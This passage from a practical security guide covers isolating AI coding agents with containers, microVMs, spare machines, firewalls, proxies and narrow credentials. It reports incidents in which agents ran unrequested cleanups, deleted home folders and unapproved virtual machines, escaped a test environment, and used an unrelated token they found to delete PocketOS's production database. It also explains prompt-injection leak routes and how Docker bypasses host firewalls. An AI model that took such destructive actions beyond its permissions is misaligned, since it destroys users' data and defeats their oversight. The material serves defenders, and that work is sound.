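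YoloFS protects only files, so it cannot hold back an email or a change to an online database. Once the user commits a change, restoring the old version requires a backup. It also runs only on Linux, and Craig was using Windows. On a Linux machine with a similar link, the list at the end of the session would have contained about 55,000 deletions instead of the roughly 7,000 he expected. The live files would have survived if he had noticed the difference before committing.

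## Running the agent on a separate machine

In July 2026 Matt Shumer, founder of the AI start-up OthersideAI, wrote on X that OpenAI's flagship model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accidentally deleted "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes his screenshot, which shows the agent running `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, which lets the agent run commands directly on the computer.

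Two other developers complained at about the same time. Joey Kudish said that after finishing his task, the model started a cleanup he had not asked for. It gave a subagent (a second agent that works for the first) a wrong or incomplete path, and the subagent began deleting files from his home directory. Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautioned that such posts were not statistically reliable evidence against the model.

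OpenAI did find a pattern in a handful of these deletions, though. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team, explained that most happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox and no auto review, an automatic check meant to block risky actions. To get a temporary folder, the model tried to redirect `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's home folder. It then deleted the home folder by mistake. This could happen if, for example, the model redirected `$HOME` for one command only and a later cleanup command deleted `$HOME`, which by then pointed to the real folder again. Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory to a similar mistake a month later.

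Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* applies this explanation to Shumer's loss, and the explanation fits his account. OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The company promised more safeguards, and Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported a patch in August.

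A separate machine limits the damage from many faults, not just the one that a patch removes. Inside a container or virtual machine, `$HOME` refers to a different folder, which normally contains only what the user, the agent and its tools have put there. The same mistaken command would have emptied that folder and left the Mac's files intact, except any that Shumer had shared with the agent.

### Four places to put an agent

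A hostile program in a container may be able to reach the host if the kernel they share has a security flaw. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* notes that this has happened. To escape a virtual machine, the program would also have to break through hardware-enforced virtualization. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) makes the same argument and points out that Amazon uses microVMs, small virtual machines that start fast, in two of its cloud services.

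A container confines a stray deletion command, the kind of mistake Sottiaux described, as well as a virtual machine does. The difference between the two matters more if an attacker has taken control of the agent through a prompt injection, or if a capable agent tries to escape on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used a chain of security flaws to leave a test environment and break into the AI platform Hugging Face. Prasakis cites this as a sign that powerful agents are hard to contain.

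A spare computer shares no hardware with the user's own machine, but it usually shares the home or office network. A rented server is normally a virtual machine in a data centre, so it is outside that network too.

| Place | What separates it from the user's machine | Set-up | Daily friction | Main remaining risk to the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, which hides the rest of the system | Medium | Tools, logins and network connections need configuring inside | Flaws in the kernel; the shared folder |
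| Virtual machine | Its own kernel on simulated hardware | High by hand, low with a ready-made product | As for a container, and it takes memory from the host | The shared folder |
| Spare computer | Separate hardware | Buying or clearing a computer, then keeping it updated | Moving files across; reinstalling to start afresh | The shared network |
| Rented server | Separate hardware on another network | Renting it and securing the login | Uploading and downloading files; a running bill | Files the user brings back and runs |

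All four stop the agent from mistakenly deleting files that the user has not shared with it. They also keep the keys and passwords on the user's own computer out of reach if a prompt injection takes over the agent. But the agent can still damage the files it works on, leak them if no firewall rule prevents it, and run up a bill for model calls. Anthropic adds that isolation doesn't change what the harness sends to the model's provider, which receives the user's prompts and every file the model reads.

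There is little evidence on the everyday difficulties of working this way. Prasakis ran an informal survey of 80 people from his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and groups at his university, Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 ran them in an isolated environment and seven used to. Among these 33 people, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with network connections, seven found file sharing hard or slow, and four said the environment was slow or slowed down their machine. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

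Another 35 had never isolated an agent, and 21 of them had never considered it, even though a third of the group worked in security. Prasakis expects the share of isolated agents to be lower among users in general. Many people, then, have never thought of isolating an agent, let alone had trouble with the tools.

### A project folder shared into a microVM

Suppose a developer wants Claude Code to work on a web shop in the folder `~/shop`, which uses code from `~/shared-libs`. Docker Sandboxes is a product that runs coding agents in microVMs. Its command `sbx run claude ~/shop ~/shared-libs:ro` boots a microVM, starts Claude Code inside and shares both folders with it. The `:ro` suffix makes the second folder read-only.

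Inside the microVM, the agent can install software, change system settings and even destroy the operating system without affecting the developer's computer. The microVM gives it no access to the developer's photographs or login keys, the programs running on the host, or the secrets in the host's environment variables. The agent can read the library code but can't change it.

The shop folder is different because the agent works on the real folder, not a copy, so its edits appear on the host immediately. It can change or delete anything there, including the Git history in `.git`, and read any passwords the developer has left in a settings file. A microVM would have protected most of Shumer's Mac, but any project he had shared with it would still have needed a backup.

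A less obvious danger is that the developer may run code the agent changed outside the microVM after the session. Suppose a hidden instruction in a downloaded package leads the agent to add a harmful line to the shop's test script. Inside the microVM, that line can do no more than the agent could. But if the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal on the host, the line runs with the developer's privileges and can reach everything the microVM kept from the agent.

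The same applies to build scripts, the editor's project settings, the harness's own settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at moments such as a commit. Anthropic warns that an isolated session with write access to Claude Code's configuration files can leave behind permission rules or add-on programs that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a lighter wrapper that works without a virtual machine, blocks writes to several such files by default. Anthropic still advises users to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

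The simplest precaution is to run the tests and the shop's preview inside the microVM too, and to read the changes before running anything on the host. Git's usual list of changes is not enough for this because it leaves out the contents of `.git`, where the hooks are, and any files that Git is configured to ignore.

A stricter arrangement has no shared folder. The agent works on a separate clone inside the microVM, and the developer fetches the finished commits from it. The agent can't touch the original folder, and Git does not transfer hooks with the commits. This adds a step to every round of changes, and the developer still has to read the code before running it.

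### Docker Sandboxes

Docker, best known for its container software, released the product in January 2026. Docker claims in *Sandboxes* that a microVM starts in seconds and that real credentials never enter it. The software runs on macOS, Windows and Linux, supports Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and several other agents, and is free to use on the user's own computer.

Docker sandboxes are useful for agents that have to build and run containers themselves. According to Docker, an agent inside an ordinary container needs elevated privileges to do this, which weakens the barrier around it. Each Docker sandbox has a private copy of Docker's engine, the program that manages containers. The agent can use this engine freely but can't see or control the containers on the host.

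Docker Sandboxes starts agents with their permission prompts switched off. Docker says this is safe because "the sandbox is the safety, not the prompt", and that the agent has "no path back to the host". The claim about the host is too strong when the project folder is writable, since the agent can leave code there that the user later runs on the host. Whether the sandbox can replace the prompts depends on what the user wants to keep safe, because the microVM doesn't stop the agent from deleting the project.

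Technical leads at the University of Cambridge are trying out the product with Claude Code. They chose it because a developer's computer often holds cloud credentials and keys to live systems. They start each sandbox with a network setting that permits common development services and blocks everything else, and they share further folders only when a task needs them. The university describes the trial as provisional and says the sandbox doesn't replace a review of the agent's changes. It bases its confidence in the barrier on the design, not on an attempt to break it.

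### SideKernel

Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM for Claude Code on Macs, to remove the difficulties people reported in his survey. Typing `sidekernel` in a folder starts a new microVM with that folder shared. The agent can then write to the folder without the user making a separate decision to allow it, but Prasakis argues that this matches what users expect, because an agent on the host would have the same access.

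The program that runs the microVM uses Apple's virtualization framework, and the microVM runs Ubuntu on a stripped-down Linux kernel. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, it runs a command to request it, and the user has to approve the transfer outside the microVM. A proxy on the host forwards the agent's requests to Anthropic and adds the Claude login to them, so the login stays out of the microVM, except briefly if the user first signs in from inside. A setting can block all network access except to Anthropic's service, and the agent can't restore access without the user's approval.

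Each session starts in a fresh microVM, but the `save` command keeps installed software and settings for later sessions. It would also keep anything harmful that the agent had installed. When a program in the microVM starts accepting network connections, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac. This lets a developer preview a website without any configuration, but Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could offer the Mac a harmful service in the same way.

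SideKernel works only with Claude Code and only on Macs with Apple processors. Prasakis tested it on M1 and M4 chips, with one version of macOS. Because the microVM runs Linux, an agent inside can't test native Mac applications. He did not measure SideKernel's effect on speed or memory use, and nobody has formally reviewed its security.

He also compared it with its competitors. From a list of 21 other sandboxes, he selected the five that run coding agents in microVMs on a Mac, one of which he could not get to work. He ran the remaining products through 23 tests based on the three most common complaints in the survey. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in feature for the task, even if that feature was awkward to use.

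| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Set-up (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel's developer chose and ran the tests, though he fixed the criteria beforehand to reduce bias. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel tied for first place but failed mostly different tests. Docker Sandboxes failed two tests of copying and pasting, one of reusing the Mac's Claude login and one of file-change notifications. SideKernel also failed the notification test, but its other failures affect the user's control over the agent. It has no log of the websites the agent contacts, no way to allow chosen sites while blocking the rest, and no protected store for credentials other than Claude's. On these results, Docker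 Sandboxes is the better choice for someone who mainly wants containment, though none of the tests measured how hard either microVM is to escape.

All five products failed the notification test, in which a program inside the microVM waits for a file to change while the user edits that file on the Mac. As a result, a website preview running inside the microVM may not refresh after such an edit.

### Spare computers and rented servers

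*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that contains sensitive data. It recommends an isolated environment instead, such as a dedicated device or a separate cloud server. The guidance draws on the experience of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

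Running OpenClaw on a dedicated machine limits what an attacker can find if they get in. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over ten in the most severe class, which could let a remote attacker take over the system. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed many of them.

IMDA also warns that basic containerisation may not isolate the agent well enough without measures such as restricted outbound traffic and audit logs. It gives both Docker and virtual machines as examples, but its reason is that containers share the host's kernel. Virtual machines don't, so the warning is a stronger argument against relying on a plain container than against using a virtual machine.

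A spare computer suits an assistant like OpenClaw, which may run day and night. The owner can stop it by unplugging the machine. An old laptop needs wiping first, because it may still hold saved passwords, browser logins and synchronised folders. The owner can put the machine on a guest network, which many home routers offer, to keep the agent away from other computers and storage devices in the house.

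Spare computers seem to be rare among programmers. Of the 26 people in Prasakis's survey who isolated their agents, only two had one, while 12 used Docker Sandboxes and nine used a full virtual machine.

A rented server needs no hardware at home, but the user pays for its running time and hands the files to a hosting company. Docker charges $0.07 an hour for its smallest cloud sandbox and $1.12 for its largest. Running one continuously for 30 days would cost about $50 or $806, plus model use. Anthropic's cloud sessions take even less work because Claude Code runs on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. The user needs a Claude subscription and, in most cases, a GitHub account. According to Anthropic, a proxy keeps the full GitHub login outside the virtual machine and gives the agent credentials with a limited scope.

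A server that already does important work is a poor place to run an agent. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint to the makers of Codex, lasertiger claims that the agent wrecked a server it was only supposed to restart, at a cost of more than $10,000. Nobody has confirmed this. The user was running a version of Linux made for Amazon's cloud, so the agent was probably on a rented machine. If so, the user's own computer was safe, but the agent could still reach the valuable server.

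An agent's machine should therefore contain only what the user can accept losing, which also makes it easy to replace. IMDA tells users to expect to rebuild the machine from a clean image (a stored copy of a working system) after a break-in or strange behaviour. Restarting is not enough, because injected instructions saved in OpenClaw's long-term memory can influence later sessions. Rebuilding is quick with a virtual machine or a rented server and slower with a spare computer. By default, OpenClaw's logs go to a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart, so anyone who wants to know what went wrong should store them elsewhere from the start.

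### The accounts behind the machine

None of the four places protects the accounts that the agent is logged in to. A more isolated machine would not have saved Summer Yue's emails, because the agent would still have been logged in to her mail account. A microVM would not have saved Lemos's database either if the microVM had contained a working login for that database.

OpenAI recorded a related failure when testing GPT-5.6. Ticong reports that a user approved removing three named virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their running programs and force-deleted their workspaces, possibly losing unsaved work. A virtual machine confines the agent inside it, but an agent with permission to manage virtual machines can delete them.

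Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel keep login credentials outside the agent's machine, so an attacker who controls the agent can't copy them for later use. But the proxy still adds the credentials to the agent's requests. If they grant permission to delete a code repository, the agent can delete it.

The user has to limit what the account itself may do, and IMDA recommends accounts and credentials that exist only for the agent. It also points out that recovery may have to go beyond the machine. Restoring a clean image doesn't undo changes the agent has made in online storage or other connected services, so the user has to find and reverse them one service at a time.

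## Cutting the agent off from most of the internet

An agent on a separate machine can't open the user's other files, but it can usually still send anything it does read to any site on the internet. Restricting its outbound connections blocks most of those sites. This is mainly a defence against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction to send a password somewhere fails if the agent can't connect to the destination.

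Network isolation does less against mistakes. Craig's cleanup script deleted files on his own disk, and Summer Yue's agent deleted her email through a mail service that she would have had to let it reach. But isolation can stop a mistaken command from reaching another computer. If Bruno Lemos's live database was on a separate computer, blocking the agent's access to that computer would have prevented it from emptying the database.

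The usual tool is a firewall, which allows or blocks network traffic according to a list of rules. Most rules refer to IP addresses, the numbers computers use to find each other, and ports, the numbers that indicate which service a connection is for. People and programs use names such as `github.com`, so a program must look up the matching address on a name server before connecting.

### The firewall in Anthropic's dev container

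A dev container is a container that a code editor such as VS Code connects to. The developer edits files as usual, but commands run inside the container. Anthropic's *Development containers* describes one for Claude Code that includes a firewall script, `init-firewall.sh`. Anthropic offers this container as a working example for users to adapt, not as a maintained product.

The script first deletes the container's existing firewall rules, except those Docker needs for name lookups. It then adds new rules, which treat outgoing traffic as follows.

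| Destination | Decision | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Any server, for name lookups | Allow | Finding the address that belongs to a name |
| Any server, for SSH | Allow | Encrypted logins, and sending code to a Git host |
| Other programs in the same container | Allow | Tests and website previews |
| The network that the container shares with the host | Allow | Contact with the user's computer |
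| GitHub | Allow | Fetching and publishing code |
| Eight named sites | Allow | The model, packages, the editor and usage statistics |
| Anything else | Refuse | |

The script downloads GitHub's own list of its address ranges. For the eight named sites, it looks up each name and stores the resulting addresses. One of the eight is Anthropic's model service, and another is the npm registry, which supplies JavaScript packages. Three more supply VS Code's add-ons and updates. The last three receive error reports and usage statistics. Anthropic describes this reporting as optional, so a user who turns it off can also remove those three sites to reduce the number of places that can receive data.

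Another rule allows replies on connections that are already open. For everything else, the script changes the default from "allow" to "refuse". It also adds a last rule that answers a forbidden request with an immediate error. Without it, the request would get no answer, and the agent might wait a minute or more before giving up.

Finally, the script tests the result. It tries to open `example.com`, which is not on the list, to catch a firewall that blocks nothing. Then it contacts GitHub to catch one that blocks too much. It stops with an error if the first connection succeeds or the second fails. The developer mfyz built a similar container with a test page that requests a cat fact from a permitted site and a dog picture from a blocked one, so anyone can see whether the firewall works.

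The firewall runs in the same container as Claude Code, but the agent can't change its rules because Anthropic's container runs Claude Code as an ordinary user and changes require administrator rights. The container needs two extra permissions from Docker to manage its network. Anthropic says users can leave out both the script and the permissions and rely on their own network controls.

The rules for name lookups and SSH allow connections to any server, not just those on the allowlist. A user who never needs SSH can delete that rule, and one who does can restrict it to the Git host. mfyz's version has no general rule for SSH. The rule for the shared network also allows connections to a block of 256 addresses, which in Docker's usual arrangement contains the host and sometimes other containers. The agent may therefore be able to reach a database that the developer runs in a neighbouring container.

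The order of the steps also matters when a lookup fails. Anthropic's script collects the addresses before closing the network. If it can't fetch GitHub's list or find an address for one of the eight names, it stops early and leaves outgoing traffic open in a newly started container, so the user has to notice the error message. mfyz's script closes the network first, so a failed lookup leaves one site unreachable and the block in place. A third variant, described in cspace's *Firewall & Security*, logs a warning and continues when a lookup fails, but stops the container from starting properly if either of the two final tests fails. Both alternatives are safer for users who leave an agent unattended.

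### Three requests through the firewall

Suppose the agent needs a package for the web shop it is working on and runs `npm install`. First, npm looks up the address of `registry.npmjs.org` through a name server, which the lookup rule permits. It then tries to connect to that address. The firewall lets the request out because the address is on its list, and the package comes back as a reply on the open connection. The firewall does not examine the package, so any malicious code in it can now run in the container.

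Next, the agent follows installation instructions to download a tool from a site it has never used. The name lookup works again, but the address it returns isn't in the list, so the last rule refuses the connection. The agent receives an error and can look for the same tool in the npm registry or tell the user what it needs. If the malicious package tries to send a password file to its author's server, the firewall refuses that connection too. It doesn't need to recognise the package as malicious, because it blocks every program from reaching an address outside the list.

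In the third request, the agent uploads files to GitHub, and the upload goes through because GitHub's addresses are in the list. The user may have asked for this. But GitHub has many millions of users, and the firewall checks only the address. It cannot distinguish the user's own repository from a stranger's, or detect whether the files contain a finished feature or passwords.

Anthropic says a container like this one supports unattended work with the permission prompts switched off, because the firewall blocks most destinations. But it also warns that when the prompts are off, the container doesn't stop a malicious project from sending out anything inside it, including the user's Claude Code login. It therefore recommends dev containers only for repositories the developer trusts, and advises against putting SSH keys or cloud credentials inside.

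That is less protection than many users would expect from a firewall that blocks traffic by default. It stops leaks to arbitrary servers, which are the easiest kind for an attacker to set up, but not leaks through a permitted service. It is better suited to a developer whose own project depends on hundreds of packages by strangers than to someone examining a suspicious repository.

### Keeping strangers out, or keeping data in

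Anthropic's script restricts traffic in both directions. Several guides for people who run OpenClaw at home or on a rented server restrict only one. Lucktemberg, in *How to Harden OpenClaw Security*, gives these two commands in the first of three levels of protection:

```
ufw default deny incoming
ufw default allow outgoing
```

The program `ufw` (Uncomplicated Firewall) is a simpler way to manage Linux firewall rules. solomonneas.dev's *Security Hardening*, a guide for an agent that runs day and night, contains the same two rules. mejba.me's *UFW Firewall*, a lesson from an online course, also includes them and describes a few such rules as "enough" for a rented server with OpenClaw. Both rules are `ufw`'s defaults when it is switched on, and Ubuntu describes the defaults as fine for "the average home user".

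The first command does protect the agent. OpenClaw's control service, the Gateway, listens for connections on port 18789. Lucktemberg writes that within 48 hours of OpenClaw suddenly becoming popular, researchers had found dashboards that were open to anyone on the internet and leaking keys and conversations. `deny incoming` blocks strangers from connecting to that port unless the user has made an exception.

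But a prompt injection doesn't need an incoming connection. When an agent opens a web page or checks a mailbox, it makes the connection itself, and the text arrives as a reply, which the firewall has to let in for browsing to work. If the agent follows instructions in that text to send a file somewhere, the second command allows that too. Ubuntu chose these defaults for average home users, who decide which sites to visit, whereas an agent may go to a site because the last page it read included instructions to do so.

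Lucktemberg covers outgoing traffic only in his third level, which he says is for specific needs, and he tells most users to stop at the second. The second level limits the agent to a short list of shell commands that excludes the usual download programs. This helps, but the server's firewall still allows all outgoing traffic. The guide from solomonneas.dev doesn't mention limits on outgoing traffic, even in its closing list of measures it leaves out, which includes separating parts of the network and detecting intrusions.

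Another option is to restrict outgoing traffic by network. *Secure Deployment in Docker* describes a design where OpenClaw can use the internet but can't reach other devices on the home network, and those devices can reach it only through an encrypted tunnel. This protects a backup drive or another computer in the house from a hijacked agent without requiring a list of permitted sites, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending data to the internet.

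### How Docker gets around the host's firewall

Even the `ufw` rules for incoming traffic may fail if the agent runs in Docker. Linux groups its traffic rules into chains. The `INPUT` chain applies to traffic addressed to the computer itself, `OUTPUT` to traffic from its own programs, and `FORWARD` to traffic that the computer passes on to another destination. Linux treats a container as another destination, so traffic to it goes through `FORWARD` instead of `INPUT`.

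Suppose a user runs OpenClaw in a container and publishes port 18789, which connects that port on the server to the same port in the container. Docker adds its own rules to redirect incoming traffic to the container. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that this happens before the traffic reaches the `INPUT` and `OUTPUT` chains that `ufw` uses, "effectively ignoring your firewall configuration". Anyone who can reach the server can therefore reach the port, even though `ufw status` still shows that incoming traffic is denied. The user believes the firewall is protecting OpenClaw, but the only barrier is OpenClaw's own login, which is on by default.

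The simplest fix is to publish the port only to the server itself by writing `127.0.0.1:18789:18789` in Docker's settings, where `127.0.0.1` is the address a computer uses for itself. Lucktemberg's configuration does this, and the user connects through an encrypted tunnel.

If other computers need direct access, the user can add rules to `DOCKER-USER`, a chain that Docker reserves for user rules and processes before its own. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives an example that permits replies, connections from private networks, and connections to the two standard web ports, and drops all other new connections. It also recommends scanning the server's public address to check that only the intended ports are open.

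This protection can fail in two ways. Rules that name a particular network connection, such as `eth0`, may do nothing, without an error, on a server where that connection has a different name. IPv6, the newer form of internet address, also has its own set of rules, so a user who has switched on IPv6 for Docker needs a matching policy there. The same applies to Anthropic's dev container, whose script only writes rules for the older form, IPv4.

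OpenClaw's example also restricts only incoming traffic. Docker normally gives containers private addresses, and the example allows new connections from private addresses, so the agent can still connect to the internet as before. Anyone who wants to limit those connections in the same rule set has to add rules for the containers' addresses before the rule that allows private addresses.

The bypass also matters in an emergency. Lucktemberg's instructions for a suspected break-in include `ufw deny out to any`, which blocks new outgoing connections from programs that run directly on the server. A Docker container's traffic doesn't pass through that rule, so the user has to shut the container down, which is another step in Lucktemberg's instructions.

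Anthropic's script avoids this problem because its rules apply inside the container's own network, before outgoing traffic reaches Docker or the host.

### Checking addresses, checking names, or having no network

Anthropic's firewall filters by IP address, but its list of permitted sites consists mostly of domain names, which the script converts to addresses once, when it runs. If a permitted site later moves to a new address, the firewall blocks it until the script runs again. A more serious problem is that the firewall may permit sites that aren't on the list, because large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses.

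A proxy, which is a program that makes web requests on behalf of other programs, can check the name itself. The agent tells the proxy which site to contact, and the proxy looks for that name in its list. With an encrypted site, the proxy can normally see the site's name but not the page or the data. Its log is also easier to use, because it shows that the agent requested `docs.example.org` rather than just a number.

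A proxy only controls the traffic that goes through it. Most programs have a proxy setting, but a program can ignore it, so something else has to block direct connections. Infrashift's *Egress Filtering for AI Agents* describes one way to do this, using firewall rules to redirect all traffic for the two standard web ports to Squid, a widely used proxy, inside the agent's container.

Lucktemberg's third level puts the proxy in a separate container. The agent's container is on an internal network with no connection to the internet. Two other containers are connected to both that network and the internet. One forwards calls to the model provider, and the other runs Squid with a list of permitted sites. A program that ignores the proxy setting can't reach the internet directly. To check this, the user requests GitHub from inside the agent's container, which should work, and then an unlisted site,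 which Squid should refuse with a 403 error.

A more precise check does not help if the list permits too many sites. Lucktemberg's written policy says that the list should exclude cloud storage and social media, but his sample list includes `.facebook.com` and `.google.com`. The leading dot permits every site whose name ends that way, so `.google.com` covers Google Drive. The list also permits Slack, Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp because OpenClaw's users talk to it through them. A stranger can have an account on any of these sites and services and receive messages or files there. Lucktemberg notes that an attacker might misuse approved domains. A user who talks to the agent only through Telegram should remove the other chat services from the list.

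The strictest option is to give the agent no network access. This is the default in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which, according to Anthropic, blocks all network access until the user lists the permitted sites. If the settings file is missing, the runtime starts with the network blocked, and if the file is damaged, it does not start. A mistake in the settings is therefore more likely to stop the agent's work than to open the network.

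However, an agent can't work entirely offline if its model runs on a company's servers. Claude Code needs `api.anthropic.com` for the model, and two more Anthropic sites if the user signs in with an account instead of an API key. The closest practical setting is to allow connections only to the model provider, as SideKernel can do. Another option is to leave the harness connected but block network access for the commands it runs, such as build scripts and tests. Someone who runs the model on their own computer could cut the connection completely.

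| Method | What it checks | Main weakness | Work for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address filter | The number of the destination | Addresses change, and unrelated sites can share one | Running the script again when a permitted site stops working |
| Proxy with a list of names | The name of the site | Needs a second barrier that closes the direct route | Setting up the proxy and reading its log |
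| Model provider only | Whether the destination is the provider | The agent can't install packages or look anything up | Supplying packages and documents beforehand |

For a coding agent that works with a few well-known services, an address filter is a large improvement on an open connection, and Anthropic's script is an easy way to set one up. The proxy is worth the extra effort when the agent needs sites that share addresses with other sites, or when the user wants to know what the agent tried to contact. Letting the agent connect only to its model suits jobs such as sorting documents or reviewing existing code, where everything it needs is already in the folder.

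### What NVIDIA and Cambridge advise

NVIDIA's Red Team attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the team considers mandatory for agents: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, blocking file writes outside the agent's working folder, and blocking changes to configuration files anywhere. The team recommends a virtual machine but doesn't require one, so it ranks the network limit above the choice between a container and a microVM.

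It gives two reasons for limiting network access. An attacker who has taken over the agent could use an open connection to control the machine remotely, explore it and look for a way out. They could also use it to collect secrets, which are often in the project folder the agent has to read.

NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce the limit, because the harness can't control what a shell command does once it runs. A person should approve each new connection, and a tight allowlist should keep the number of approval requests low. The list can work by proxy, address or port. NVIDIA also recommends sending name lookups only to trusted servers, since each lookup sends a message out of the machine. Anthropic's dev container restricts lookups less.

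NVIDIA bases the guidance on the team's experience and gives no figures for how many attacks each control stopped. The guidance is also written for companies, and one of its suggestions is a central list of forbidden destinations that employees can't override. A person working alone can always override their own list, so the nearest equivalent is to keep the settings where the agent can't change them.

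The University of Cambridge takes a similar approach in its trial of Docker Sandboxes. Its technical leads start with the Balanced setting, which allows access only to common development services, because outgoing access is "exactly the kind of thing prompt injection can try to abuse". They want each sandbox to have only the access its project needs.

When a project needs another site, the developer adds it to a small file kept with the code. They could also permit the site with a single command, but only on their own machine, and after a few months nobody would know what each sandbox could reach. With the file, a colleague reviews each new site before accepting it. The file is useful even for someone working alone, because its history shows when each site was added. But the agent can edit the folder containing the file, so the reviewer has to consider that the agent may have added the new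 entry.

### Why the list keeps growing

When a blocked request turns out to be legitimate, its site is added to the list of allowed sites. For example, a package may download part of itself from a second server during installation, or a test may call an outside service. Cambridge's developers can run `sbx policy log` to see what the sandbox blocked and why. In Lucktemberg's set-up, the same information is in Squid's log.

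Lucktemberg estimates that his third level takes two to three hours to build by hand and an hour a month to maintain. He advises users to write down a reason for each site they allow, add new sites on trial while watching the logs, and remove any that the agent hasn't contacted in 90 days. He also supplies a small program that warns about entries as broad as `.com`, which would permit every site with that ending. Such entries are tempting when the agent keeps stopping. mfyz also considers this upkeep a drawback and thinks the arrangement is probably overkill for casual work on personal projects.

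That is reasonable for someone who watches the agent work on a hobby project with no secrets in it. It is less reasonable for an agent that runs overnight and reads material from strangers, even on a small project, because the damage depends on what the agent can read.

Whatever the method, the list needs testing from inside the agent's environment after installation and after every change, because a design that looks closed may still have gaps. In 2026, even the environments that AI laboratories had built to test their own agents were less isolated than intended.

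Any allowlist that lets the agent do useful work still leaves two ways for data to get out. The model's provider receives every file the agent reads, and the agent can send data to any permitted site that accepts uploads, messages or posts. A longer list includes more of these sites.

This makes an allowlist much better suited to a coding agent than to a general assistant. The coding agent can do most of its work with a code host, a package registry and its model. An assistant that plans trips or compares prices has to open sites its owner has never heard of, so a list short enough to prevent leaks would also stop it from doing its job. Lucktemberg suggests dividing such work among several agents, such as one that organises files without internet access and one that programs without credentials. A third agent can browse freely if it holds no private files or passwords to leak.

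## Giving the agent narrow credentials: the PocketOS deletion

Once a firewall lets an agent reach an online service, the agent's credential determines what it can do there. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, found a credential that the company had created for managing web addresses. The agent used it to delete the company's live database in nine seconds.

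### One call to Railway

PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud service that runs its customers' programs and stores their data. The data was on a volume, which works like a disk attached to a program. PocketOS also had a staging environment, a test version of the product where developers try changes before making them in production, the version customers use.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The agent was running in the code editor Cursor and using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder's post on X, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which required an API token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS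 had created this token to add and remove custom domains for its services.

The agent sent Railway a single web request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. The token was valid, so Railway's software deleted the volume immediately. It was the production volume, and the backups Crane could see disappeared with it.

The next morning, people came to collect their rental cars and PocketOS's customers had no record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

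Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, while he was still angry with Cursor and Railway. But Railway's account matches his on the token and the call. According to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, he later went through the session log on video, including the point where the agent found the keys by itself. The agent's reason for the deletion is less certain. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

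### What Railway recovered and changed

The missing data still existed. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Techzine's earlier report that the last few months could not be fully recovered appears to be out of date.

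Railway keeps a second set of backups at another site in case a data centre fails. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that the deletion had also spread to the backup records, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard where customers manage their projects. Crane could not restore them himself, and his customers worked without the data for most of a weekend.

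When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the deletion already took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel it before then. Deletions through the API had no such delay. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee confirmed that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to backups. It also promised to show customers more clearly what a token can access when they create it.

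The delay applies to deleting a volume, but not to deleting the data inside it. docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* describes a customer who ran a command that deletes a whole section of a database. The volume was still there, so there was no volume deletion to cancel. One reply warned that Railway could do nothing without a backup. An agent that holds the database password can cause the same loss today.

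### Four separations and what enforced them

"I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News. He had counted on separations between staging and production, between managing domains and deleting data, between what his rules allowed and what they forbade, and between the data and its backups.

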